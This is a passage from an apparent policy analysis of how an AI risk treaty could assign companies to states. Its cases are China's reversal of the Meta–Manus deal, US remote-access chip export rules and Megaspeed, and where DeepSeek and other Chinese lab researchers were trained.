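The inference is convincing because the other available laws would have served the NDRC badly. Export controls and data rules restrict what leaves China, but they give officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision with reasons.

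The NDRC did not explain which technology it was worried about, what harm it expected, or why the sale of a Singapore company counted as foreign investment in China. If the Singapore parent still owned the companies in Beijing and Wuhan, the sale may have counted because it was an indirect investment in Chinese companies, which China could review without a new theory of nationality. But that would not easily explain why the NDRC reversed the whole purchase instead of making Meta give up only the Chinese subsidiaries.

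O'Melveny's lawyers noticed that the order refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, and took this as a sign that China was looking past corporate forms to the Chinese business behind them. The word is weak evidence for this, because the Chinese phrase can mean either the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" or "the project of acquiring Manus", where the project is the deal itself. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, follows the second reading and translates the phrase as the "Manus acquisition project".

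On either reading, though, the NDRC named no company, which probably made the order harder to escape. Meta could not comply by transferring one subsidiary, nor could it object that the NDRC had named the wrong one.

Chinese state television was more direct about the purpose. According to *Manus 母公司蝴蝶效应宣布完成超 5 亿美元新一轮融资，腾讯、红杉中国等继续加持*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the broadcaster said the government was prohibiting companies from "bathing", or washing off their Chinese identity, before they go abroad. A television commentary is not a legal basis, but together with the breadth of the order, it makes it more likely that China acted because of where Manus came from, and not merely because of its remaining subsidiaries.

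### Who owns Manus now

Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent again, and on 1 September it announced that it was independent, with its founders in charge. On 8 October its parent announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) gives the sum in Singapore dollars). The other investors included Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund, two venture capital firms that backed Manus early on.

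The terms on which Meta gave up its shares are less certain. In June, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) described a planned buyback and a possible joint venture incorporated in China. In July, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) reported negotiations. In August, Caixin reported, citing unnamed sources, that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders had bought the shares back for $2 billion.

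IT之家, citing Bloomberg, reports that the founders joined the buyback and that Tencent became the largest outside investor by taking over the stake Benchmark had held before the sale to Meta. Regulators had reportedly stopped the founders from bringing in new investors at that stage and insisted on restoring the shareholdings from before Meta's purchase. If these accounts are right, the restoration was incomplete, because a Chinese investor replaced an American one.

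The parent's place of incorporation is also unclear. *Manus宣布正式恢复独立运营，创始人肖弘及团队留任* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Manus changed its operating company during the split but does not name the new one. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, identifies the parent as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. The group may now have a Chinese company at the top, or the Beijing company may only run the social media account that carried the announcement.

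Xiao has set up another Beijing company, which he owns outright, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*). The same report says Manus has not disclosed its shareholdings or how it divided intellectual property with Meta. It is also unclear whether Xiao and Ji can travel freely. The Financial Times reported in August that China planned to lift the exit bans, and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore.

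### Origin as a test

O'Melveny concludes that moving a company abroad does not put it beyond China's reach if its core technology, founders or research infrastructure came from mainland China or keep connections there. The law firm inferred this from one unexplained order, and China has not published it as a rule. Applied as a test of nationality, this standard would have given Manus the same nationality throughout, while the results of the other tests changed.

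| Date | Incorporation | Headquarters | Ownership | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, at founding | China | China | Probably China | China |
| Late 2025, before the sale | Singapore | Singapore | Mixed; percentages not public | China |
| January 2026, under Meta | Singapore, or the United States through Meta | Singapore, or the United States through Meta | United States | China |
| October 2026 | China or Singapore | Singapore when last reported, in August | Probably mostly China; percentages not public | China |

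An origin test would be very hard to evade. Investment tribunals accept restructuring done before a dispute is foreseeable, but even early restructuring cannot change where engineers first built a product. A company that developed a dangerous system in one state could not escape that state's duties by selling itself to a foreign buyer.

That permanence is also the test's main problem. Google DeepMind would count as British for ever, even if Google closed the London office and moved every researcher to California. A treaty would need a rule for when origin stops mattering, perhaps after a number of years or once most of the original team has left.

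Technology can also have more than one origin. Engineers in China built Manus's agent framework, the software that divides a task into steps and carries them out, but the framework ran on large language models from Western companies. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the suppliers Manus gained access to by moving to Singapore. Much of what the agent could do, and therefore much of any danger it posed, came from those models. A consistent origin test would assign part of Manus's risk to the United States, and the treaty would need a way to decide how much.

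### Claiming a company and disowning its risk

Suppose a treaty had been in force in January 2026, Manus had a risk of 10 units, and each state could choose its own test. China could assign the company to Singapore based on its place of incorporation, Singapore could assign it to the United States based on its ownership, and the United States could assign it back to Singapore based on the location of Manus's own headquarters. No state would then count the 10 units, yet in April China could still undo the sale on the ground that Manus was Chinese.

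The April order would not stop China from taking both positions. The NDRC gave no reasons for the order, so it did not commit itself to a general view of which companies are Chinese. This is a prediction about incentives, because China had no treaty duties for AI risk to avoid in 2026. Other governments would have the same incentive. American export controls, for example, cover American technology held by foreign companies without making those companies American for any other purpose.

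Singapore did little to claim Manus. According to a July headline from 财新网, its position was that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns. The incorporation test would have assigned Singapore the full 10 units for Manus, even though another government could reverse the company's sale.

One way to prevent such inconsistency is to hold states to their claims. A state that undoes a sale because it considers the company its own would also have to count that company's risk. The Manus case gives this rule some support. China made an American company give up a purchase it had already completed, and apparently also decided who could invest in the buyback. A government with that much influence over a company's owners could probably also obtain safety information from its managers. Governments might also claim fewer companies under the rule, since each claim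 would add to the risk they have to count.

The obvious objection is that a state can have power over a company's sale without having power over how a model is trained or used. Manus trained no language model of its own, so stopping its founders from travelling could not stop a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic. China also intervened late. Meta had four months to integrate Manus before the order, and in February Manus released new agents on the messaging service Telegram, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The reversal did affect operations, since Meta and Manus stopped sharing data and Manus later deleted some of what users had generated since the sale. These measures separated the two companies but did not make the agent safer, and an order could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had already gained.

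Power over founders is even less dependable. The reported exit bans worked because Xiao and Ji had gone to Beijing. If they had stayed in Singapore, China would have needed Singapore's help to detain them, or another way to pressure them. Even a founder who cannot leave China may be unable to shut down computers abroad if colleagues there refuse.

These were good reasons in April not to assign all of Manus's risk to China, but they had weakened by October. 张 reports in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that Manus advertised 17 jobs on the day of the funding announcement, all in Beijing. It was also forming a team to build products for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers. If companies headquartered in China now own more than half of Manus, Anthropic's ownership rule could add to this shift by cutting it off from Claude. By undoing the sale, China seems to have gained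 some of the everyday power over Manus that it lacked before.

A rule making states fully responsible for any company whose sale they can block would still go too far. If blocking a sale of DeepMind Technologies made Britain responsible for all of the laboratory's risk, ministers might let a careless buyer have it to avoid that responsibility.

A temporary presumption would be more reasonable. When a state blocks or reverses a sale because it considers the company its own, the treaty could assign the company's risk to that state unless evidence showed that someone elsewhere controlled it. The presumption would end once the parties agreed, under the treaty's ordinary test, which state the company belonged to. For Manus, China would have had to count the 10 units from 27 April or show who else controlled the company, which would have meant disclosing the new shareholdings. Singapore would still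 have had to inspect any Manus offices and computers on its territory.

The presumption would work only for formal decisions like the NDRC's order. A government could avoid it by privately pressing founders to abandon a sale, and exit bans that officials don't acknowledge would be hard for other parties to prove.

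## Megaspeed and the US remote-access rule: computers in one state, users from another

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. If a customer trains a dangerous model on rented chips, the customer, the cloud company and the chips may all be in different states. American export controls did not clearly cover this arrangement until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for some chips that foreign data centres use to serve Chinese companies. BIS also put Megaspeed on the Entity List that month.

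### A Singapore company with computers in Malaysia

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces the company's history through Singapore's company register. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023, when ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, and that November the newly formed Swiftdata became its only shareholder. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. The newspaper cites Bloomberg's description of Megaspeed as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025.

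American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Diversion would physically move the chips to China, so the location test would then assign them to China. Renting the chips to a Chinese customer would leave them where they were. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the American and Singaporean investigations are still open.

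The listing on 23 November does not settle whether Megaspeed is Chinese. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS could make that judgement without deciding Megaspeed's nationality. It named Megaspeed's parent and its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries individually, as it has to while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The remaining company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries.

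The register may not show who controlled Megaspeed. It lists Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has described her as a former chief executive, chairperson and "key controller". Singapore's police and prosecutors found too little evidence that she had committed offences over possibly false declarations about server purchases. But the police concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, cites a CNN report that the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion.

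Megaspeed is therefore Singaporean under the incorporation test, and also under the headquarters test if its managers work at its registered office. Under the ownership test, the answer depends on who owns its parent, Swiftdata, which is also in Singapore. The result of the control test is disputed. An origin test like the one China seemed to apply to Manus might make the company Chinese, while the location test would assign at least part of its business to Malaysia. Apex is much easier to classify because its parent is Alibaba.

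None of these results would show who used the chips. Even if investigators proved that Megaspeed was entirely Singaporean, Chinese companies could still have done all the training on its computers.

### How the remote-access rule works

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. The rules were less clear for Chinese companies that only rented such chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according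 to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS counts capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected sites.

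Total processing performance measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with. It is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each number in bits. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives $1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$. The threshold is then

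$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96,$$

so 757 H100s are just below it and 758 are just above. With Nvidia's newer B300, which has a rating of about 54,000, it takes only 223 chips. The limit stays the same as chips improve, so the number of chips a customer can rent without a licence will fall.

If a data centre's operator starts giving Chinese companies more access than is permitted once the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

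Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS also considers whom the direct customer serves, so a Malaysian company's computing can count if the company trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Systems used only to rank or recommend commercial products, services or content are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance might use this exemption for TikTok's recommendations but not for its chatbot, and it would have to run the two on separate computing capacity.

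### One data centre, three customers

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 3,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia. It will rent them to an American company, a Malaysian company and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| Customer | H100s | Total processing performance | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 1,200 | 19.0 million | No |
| Malaysian company | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No, unless it trains or supplies models for a covered company |
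| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes, and exceeds it |

The supplier needs a licence because the Chinese-owned subsidiary has more than 757 chips. It would need one even without that customer, because the rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (National Law Review, 2026). This requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The American customer probably would not exempt the whole shipment, since it is only renting some of the chips from a Malaysian owner.

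If an American company owned and ran the data centre instead, the exemption would remove the licence requirement for Malaysia. The supplier would still need a licence because of the Chinese-owned customer, as the data-centre requirement has no exception for American operators. Reducing that customer's share to 750 chips, or 11.9 million units, would remove this second requirement too. The operator could then serve the customer without a licence, as long as the supplier filed its reports.

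BIS now interprets its older 2023 rule as already requiring a licence if a covered company is a data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the centre's computing power. The Chinese-owned subsidiary in the example has 27%, so it would not need a licence under that rule. If it instead rented 600 chips in a data centre with only 1,000, it would have 60% and would need one, even though its 9.5 million units would be below the new threshold.

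For a risk metric, the three customers matter more than the licence. Suppose the data centre creates 30 units of risk, and each customer's share is proportional to the chips it uses. Each of these rules assigns the same total, but to different states.

| Risk assigned by | Malaysia | United States | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the computers | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Headquarters of the operator, if it is American | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
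| Customers' own headquarters | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Headquarters of customers' ultimate parents | 10 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

If each state chose its own rule, Malaysia could count by customer and record 10 units, while the United States and China could count by location and record none. The other 20 units would go uncounted.

Assigning risk by the customer's ultimate parent tracks the companies that decide what to train and keep the resulting model. It is also the only rule in the table that counts the Chinese company's use of the data centre towards China. The location rule would make Malaysia responsible for models that its own companies did not develop, and Malaysia's total would fall if the customers moved the same work to a data centre in Thailand.

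### What counts as a headquarters

Much of this depends on the meaning of "headquarters", which BIS has left open. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published in May, confirms that the older licence requirement follows the headquarters of a company or its ultimate parent, wherever the company itself is located, but does not explain how to determine where a headquarters is. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated in June, answers a question about which chips and equipment the guidance covers. An earlier set of answers, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), gives the example of a company located in China but headquartered in the United States, without explaining how its headquarters was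 determined.

That is enough for Alibaba or Google, but less helpful for a company like Manus, which has ties to both Singapore and China. An exporter could get different answers depending on whether it looked at the registered office, where the chief executive works or where the board meets. American courts use the "nerve center" test from *Hertz*, but BIS has not adopted it in this guidance.

The new rule makes the question harder because ownership and control also matter. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in a covered place. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes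 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled from covered places.

The narrower reading fits the licence requirement better, because the requirement refers to headquarters, while ownership and control appear in the instructions on checking customers. But a supplier that discovers a customer is under Chinese control would take a risk by relying on its Singapore address. A treaty could avoid the problem by defining a company's headquarters as the place where the people who approve its major training runs normally work, and adding a control test for companies whose head office is only nominal.

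### National shares of computing power

Most estimates of each country's computing power use the location test. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. These figures are based on where the machines are, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would count as Malaysian.

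Rentals in third countries could affect only the other 10%. If American companies owned all of it, the United States would have 85% by ownership. If those companies then rented all of it to Chinese customers, the shares by use would be 75% for the United States and 25% for China. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show that China's share is more sensitive to the choice of test, because ten extra points would increase it by two-thirds but the American share by less than a seventh.

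A milder assumption gives smaller differences. Suppose American companies own half of the computing power in other countries, use three percentage points of it themselves and rent two to Chinese companies. Local companies own and use the other half. Suppose also that domestic companies own and use all the computing power in the United States and China.

| Share of computing power by | United States | China | Other countries |
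|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Ownership | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Use | 78% | 17% | 5% |

The assumption about domestic use may matter most. If Chinese companies rented just 2% of the computing power in the United States, China's share by use would rise by another 1.5 points, almost as much as it rises from all rentals in third countries. The new BIS rule would not restrict those domestic rentals, because it covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and chips in an American data centre have not left the United States. BIS licences will therefore be a poor record of how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. They will also omit customers below the threshold, even though a company with 757 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres could have a large total.

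### What each state can see and stop

The host state, where the computers are, can see the hardware most easily. Customs officials can count imported chips, and a large data centre's power use is difficult to hide. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host state can also shut a data centre down by force, but Malaysia has acted more gently so far. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that the Malaysian trade ministry would advise operators not to provide space or services to the seven listed companies. Import records and electricity meters, however, cannot show which customer is using a chip, or whether the chip is training a new model or running an old one.

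The operator has better information about customers because it bills them and allocates their chips. Its home state can demand those records and order it to close an account, which is much more precise than cutting the power to a building with three customers. These powers work best when the operator has real managers in that state. Singapore has had difficulty with Megaspeed even though the company is incorporated there. None of the people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025, and the Ministry of Home Affairs partly blamed the lack of evidence against Alice Huang on limited information from the United States and other jurisdictions. When reporters visited an address registered to Swiftdata, they found an interior design firm.

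The user's state is best placed to learn what the computing is for. The Chinese company in the example would have the training plans, the researchers and probably the finished model in China, where officials could question its managers and order them to stop. The officials could not switch off the chips in Malaysia, but would rarely need to if the company obeyed. Unlike a Malaysian order, theirs would still apply if the company moved its work to another data centre. But other states would have to trust China to use this power, just as they would have to trust the United States to use it over American companies.

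The United States has a different kind of power, which comes from controlling the supply of chips. It can refuse to supply new ones and threaten operators that break its rules, but it cannot easily inspect a foreign data centre alone. American agents checked Megaspeed's site in June 2025 together with Singaporean authorities. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, about 17 months before BIS listed it. Neither the halt in sales nor the listing could recover chips that had already been delivered.

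The legal basis for this power is also uncertain when the chips are already abroad. Before issuing the rule, BIS supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. Megaspeed's listing is disputed for a different reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would do little to stop purchases of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because BIS had left out a provision it normally uses to cover foreign-made products. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware agrees with BIS about advanced chips, which another rule already covers, but thinks Megaspeed might still obtain some weaker foreign-made hardware.

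As with Google DeepMind, a treaty could assign the risk to one state, in this case that of the customer's ultimate parent company, and give tasks to others. The host state would report chips and power use, and the operator's state would make sure that operators identified their customers. The host state would also have to be able to suspend a customer's access at another treaty party's request, because the customer's own state might refuse to act. These duties would need to cover every large customer, not only those from countries under an American embargo.

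The hardest cases are customers nobody can identify. BIS puts the burden on the supplier, presuming that it knows of a prohibited use if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. A risk metric could instead put the burden on the host state, by assigning unidentified computing to the state where the chips are until someone establishes who is using them. Malaysia would then have a strong reason to demand customer records before allowing a data centre to open. But if an operator used false customer names, Malaysia might be left with risk that belonged to another state, so the treaty would have to let Malaysia correct its total later and oblige the operator's state to help.

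## DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories: where their researchers were trained

The tests used so far mostly assign DeepSeek to China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs it from Hangzhou, and its parent, High-Flyer, is a Chinese investment company. Other countries might still have contributed to DeepSeek's risk by educating its researchers. A treaty that recognised that contribution would assign part of the risk to those countries.

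### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed study of DeepSeek's staff comes from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) identified 223 researchers named on five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. They searched for each one in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and found profiles for 211 and institutional affiliations for 201. They then put each researcher's affiliations in date order to trace moves between countries.

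Of the 201 authors, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for one year and nine for five years or more. The other 41 had experience abroad but not in the United States. By 2025, only 15 of the 201 were at American institutions, while 171 were at Chinese ones.

In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, June 2026), Johnston and Zegart extended the study to two more papers.

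| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The percentages leave out authors without known affiliations, whose number rose from 22 to 85. The Chinese-only share in the update would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China and 41% if none had. The claim that more than half of DeepSeek's authors never left China is therefore less secure than it was in 2025.

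### Why an affiliation is not a degree

An affiliation in OpenAlex can come from a doctorate, a job or a few months as a visitor, and a course that produced no publications may not appear at all. DeepSeek's author lists also include people who did no research. Of the 197 people listed on its V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

More seriously, OpenAlex can mix up people who share a name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include ORCID, which issues identity numbers so that databases can tell such researchers apart. They also include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre, which are unlikely places to find language-model researchers.

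College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* uses CVs and personal websites instead. It covers the 18 core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and gives degrees for 12 of them. All 12 studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. Liang had said that nobody on the team behind an earlier model, V2, had returned from overseas.

The two sources conflict most over DeepSeek's central researchers. Zegart and Johnston found American affiliations for eight of the people who had worked on all five papers. For at least six of the eight, including Liang, College Towns lists only Chinese universities. Some of these differences could be research visits, which a list of degrees would omit. But the OpenAlex record for Zhenda Xie seems to mix up two people. It lists eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American scientific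 society, whereas College Towns found that he had taken both his degrees in China.

CVs are better evidence of where someone studied, but College Towns found them for far fewer people. Some DeepSeek staff have foreign doctorates, including Zizheng Pan (Monash University, Australia) and Xingchao Liu (University of Texas). The 24% and 30% figures probably overstate the share of authors who received substantial training in the United States.

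### Laboratories led by returnees

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has much clearer American connections. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Wire China (2025). He also worked at Google and Meta. During his doctorate he co-wrote Transformer-XL, a paper on helping language models use longer passages of text. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which many analysts compared with the best American models.

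Even Moonshot's founders were trained partly in China. All four graduated from Tsinghua, and only two went on to Carnegie Mellon, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI talents choosing homeland instead of US sparks online buzz*. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Yang met two of his co-founders at Tsinghua, including Zhou Xinyu, who is now responsible for model training.

At the larger companies, some senior researchers learned more from American employers than from American universities, so counting only their degrees would miss most of their American training. Wu Yonghui, who leads basic research at ByteDance's Seed team, studied at Nanjing University and the University of California, Riverside, then spent 17 years at Google and helped develop Gemini, according to 이's *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. Zhou Hao, who joined the Alibaba laboratory behind the Qwen models in early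 2026, had led reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Gemini, according to The Business Times' *归国者*.

These cases provide little evidence about ordinary staff. The Business Times notes that returnees are still relatively few, although many hold important positions. Zhipu, another Beijing laboratory, has hired at least one researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but its co-founder Tang Jie was also one of Yang's mentors in China. None of this evidence includes a percentage to compare with DeepSeek's.

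### Did training contribute to the risk?

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that Americans trained China's AI researchers. It points to doctorates from Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and to Microsoft's research laboratory in China. It says that researchers took home the "tacit art of doing research". Tacit skills are those people learn by practice and can't easily write down, such as judging which experiment is worth running. The argument for a risk metric would be that these skills made the laboratories more capable, that more capable laboratories create more risk, and that the metric should therefore assign some of that risk to the United States.

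How much American training mattered depends on what the researchers would have done without it. Yang had come first in his class at Tsinghua, so he would probably have become a strong researcher without Carnegie Mellon, though perhaps in another subject. At DeepSeek, people with Chinese degrees did much of the work on R1, and their professors had mostly studied in China too. This shows that a laboratory can reach the frontier without many American-trained staff, but it does not prove that American training made no difference to the people who had it.

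Zegart and Johnston found that authors with American affiliations had about twice as many citations on average as the whole group. The best students may be the most likely to go abroad, which could explain some of the difference. Mixing up researchers who share a name could also exaggerate it, since a profile that wrongly included a namesake's American job would include the namesake's citations too.

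The United States could hardly have foreseen where the training would lead. Yang began his doctorate about two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and several years before Moonshot was founded. The 49 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations were linked to 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three authors at any one institution. Zegart and Johnston conclude that no single institution could see the scale of the exchange.

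The United States also could not easily have prevented the later work. It could have refused Yang a visa in 2015, but after he graduated it could only try to persuade him to stay. Apple tried to hire him, even offering him a job in its Beijing office, according to Zijing Wu's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*. Yang's supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted never trying to start a company. The MIT researcher who joined Zhipu said he had gone home for his wife (凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026)).

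Assigning risk to a state does not imply fault, so the treaty could in principle assign a state risk that it neither foresaw nor could prevent. But if the treaty is meant to reduce risk, assigning it to a state that can do nothing about it achieves little.

Any credit for training should also fade, because researchers keep learning and old methods go out of date. One way to do this is to halve the weight at regular intervals. If the weight is $w_0$ when the training ends and halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

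$$w(t) = w_0 \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

Yang finished his doctorate in 2019. A weight that began at 50% that year would be about 10% in 2026 if it halved every three years, or 31% if it halved every ten. Nobody has measured the right rate, and it probably differs between skills. Knowledge of how Google built Gemini may be out of date within a few years, while good judgement about experiments could last a career. Any weight lost over time should return to the laboratory's own state, so that the weights still add up to one.

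Published research may have contributed as much as any degree. Anyone can read the Transformer-XL paper, so Yang's only advantage over other readers was what he had learned that the paper left out. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, considers the global open-source community key to China's progress in AI. ChatGPT also influenced DeepSeek indirectly. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Liang has said that he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular.

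If a treaty counted degrees because they spread knowledge, it would be hard to justify leaving out papers and published models. Including them would require drafters to apportion risk across the history of the whole science. Part of almost every laboratory's risk would be attributed to Google's transformer paper, and China would be assigned part of the risk from the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, which has acknowledged basing one of its main products on a Moonshot model (Fortune (2026)).

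### A laboratory of 100 researchers

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100 researchers who contribute equally, and 25 of them studied in the United States. If training counts for 10% of a researcher's contribution, the share of the laboratory's risk that moves to the United States is

$$\frac{25}{100} \times 0.10 = 2.5\%.$$

The weight can be given a definite meaning. Let $c_1$ be what a researcher contributes after training abroad, and $c_0$ what the same person would have contributed after the best alternative, such as a doctorate at Tsinghua. The part due to foreign training is then

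$$1 - \frac{c_0}{c_1}.$$

| Weight for training | Share of risk moved abroad | Units moved, if the laboratory's risk is 10 | What training abroad must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.25 | Raised the researcher's contribution by about 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.25 | Doubled it |
| 100% | 25% | 2.5 | Made a contribution possible that would otherwise have been zero |

A study could justify the 10% figure by comparing researchers who went abroad with equally good applicants who won a place but could not take it up, for instance because an embassy refused them a visa. The figure would be reasonable if the first group went on to contribute about 11% more to similar projects than the second. An effect of that size is believable, but no such comparison exists for these laboratories.

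A weight of 50% would require evidence of a much larger effect, for example that projects repeatedly failed until someone with foreign training joined, even though the other staff had read the same papers. An effect that large is possible for a few people with rare experience, such as Wu Yonghui, but unlikely for someone who spent one year as a visiting student. A weight of 100% is almost impossible to justify, because it ignores the researcher's schooling in China, first degree and later work, and DeepSeek's Chinese-trained staff show that researchers can contribute without foreign training.

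The example also assumes that researchers account for all of the laboratory's risk. If half of the risk came from a large amount of compute, the shares moved abroad would halve, to 1.25%, 6.25% and 12.5%. The shares could also be higher if researchers contributed unequally. If the 25 included the laboratory's leaders and together did 40% of the work, a weight of 50% would move 20% of the risk. Counting every researcher equally would understate Yang's importance at Moonshot, where he is one person on a team of about 300.

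The result depends as much on who counts as trained abroad as on the weight given to that training. The update found that 80 of 271 authors had American affiliations. Counting all 80 would move 3% of DeepSeek's risk to the United States at a weight of 10%, and 30% at full weight. Counting only the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States would move less than 5%, even at full weight. Counting only the R1 core contributors whose degrees College Towns found would move none.

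### A small weight or none

The best argument for giving a small weight to where researchers were trained is that some knowledge spreads only when people move. Without that weight, a laboratory full of former Gemini developers would be scored as if its staff had learned everything at home. A weight of a few per cent would count the training state's contribution without making that state responsible for most of the risk from a laboratory it cannot inspect. It might also encourage universities to teach safety to all AI students, including those who plan to leave the country.

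But even a small weight would reward governments for excluding foreign students. Any student who might later join a laboratory abroad could add to the host country's total, and the easiest way to prevent that would be to refuse the visa. In March 2025 a group of House Republicans proposed barring Chinese nationals from student visas for a different reason, national security.

Closing American universities to Chinese students would probably do little to reduce the risk. A Tsinghua careers adviser told the Financial Times that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about 50% before the pandemic. Many students who could not go to the United States would study in China instead. The total assigned to the United States would fall on paper, but the country would lose researchers who would have stayed and contacts with those who went home.

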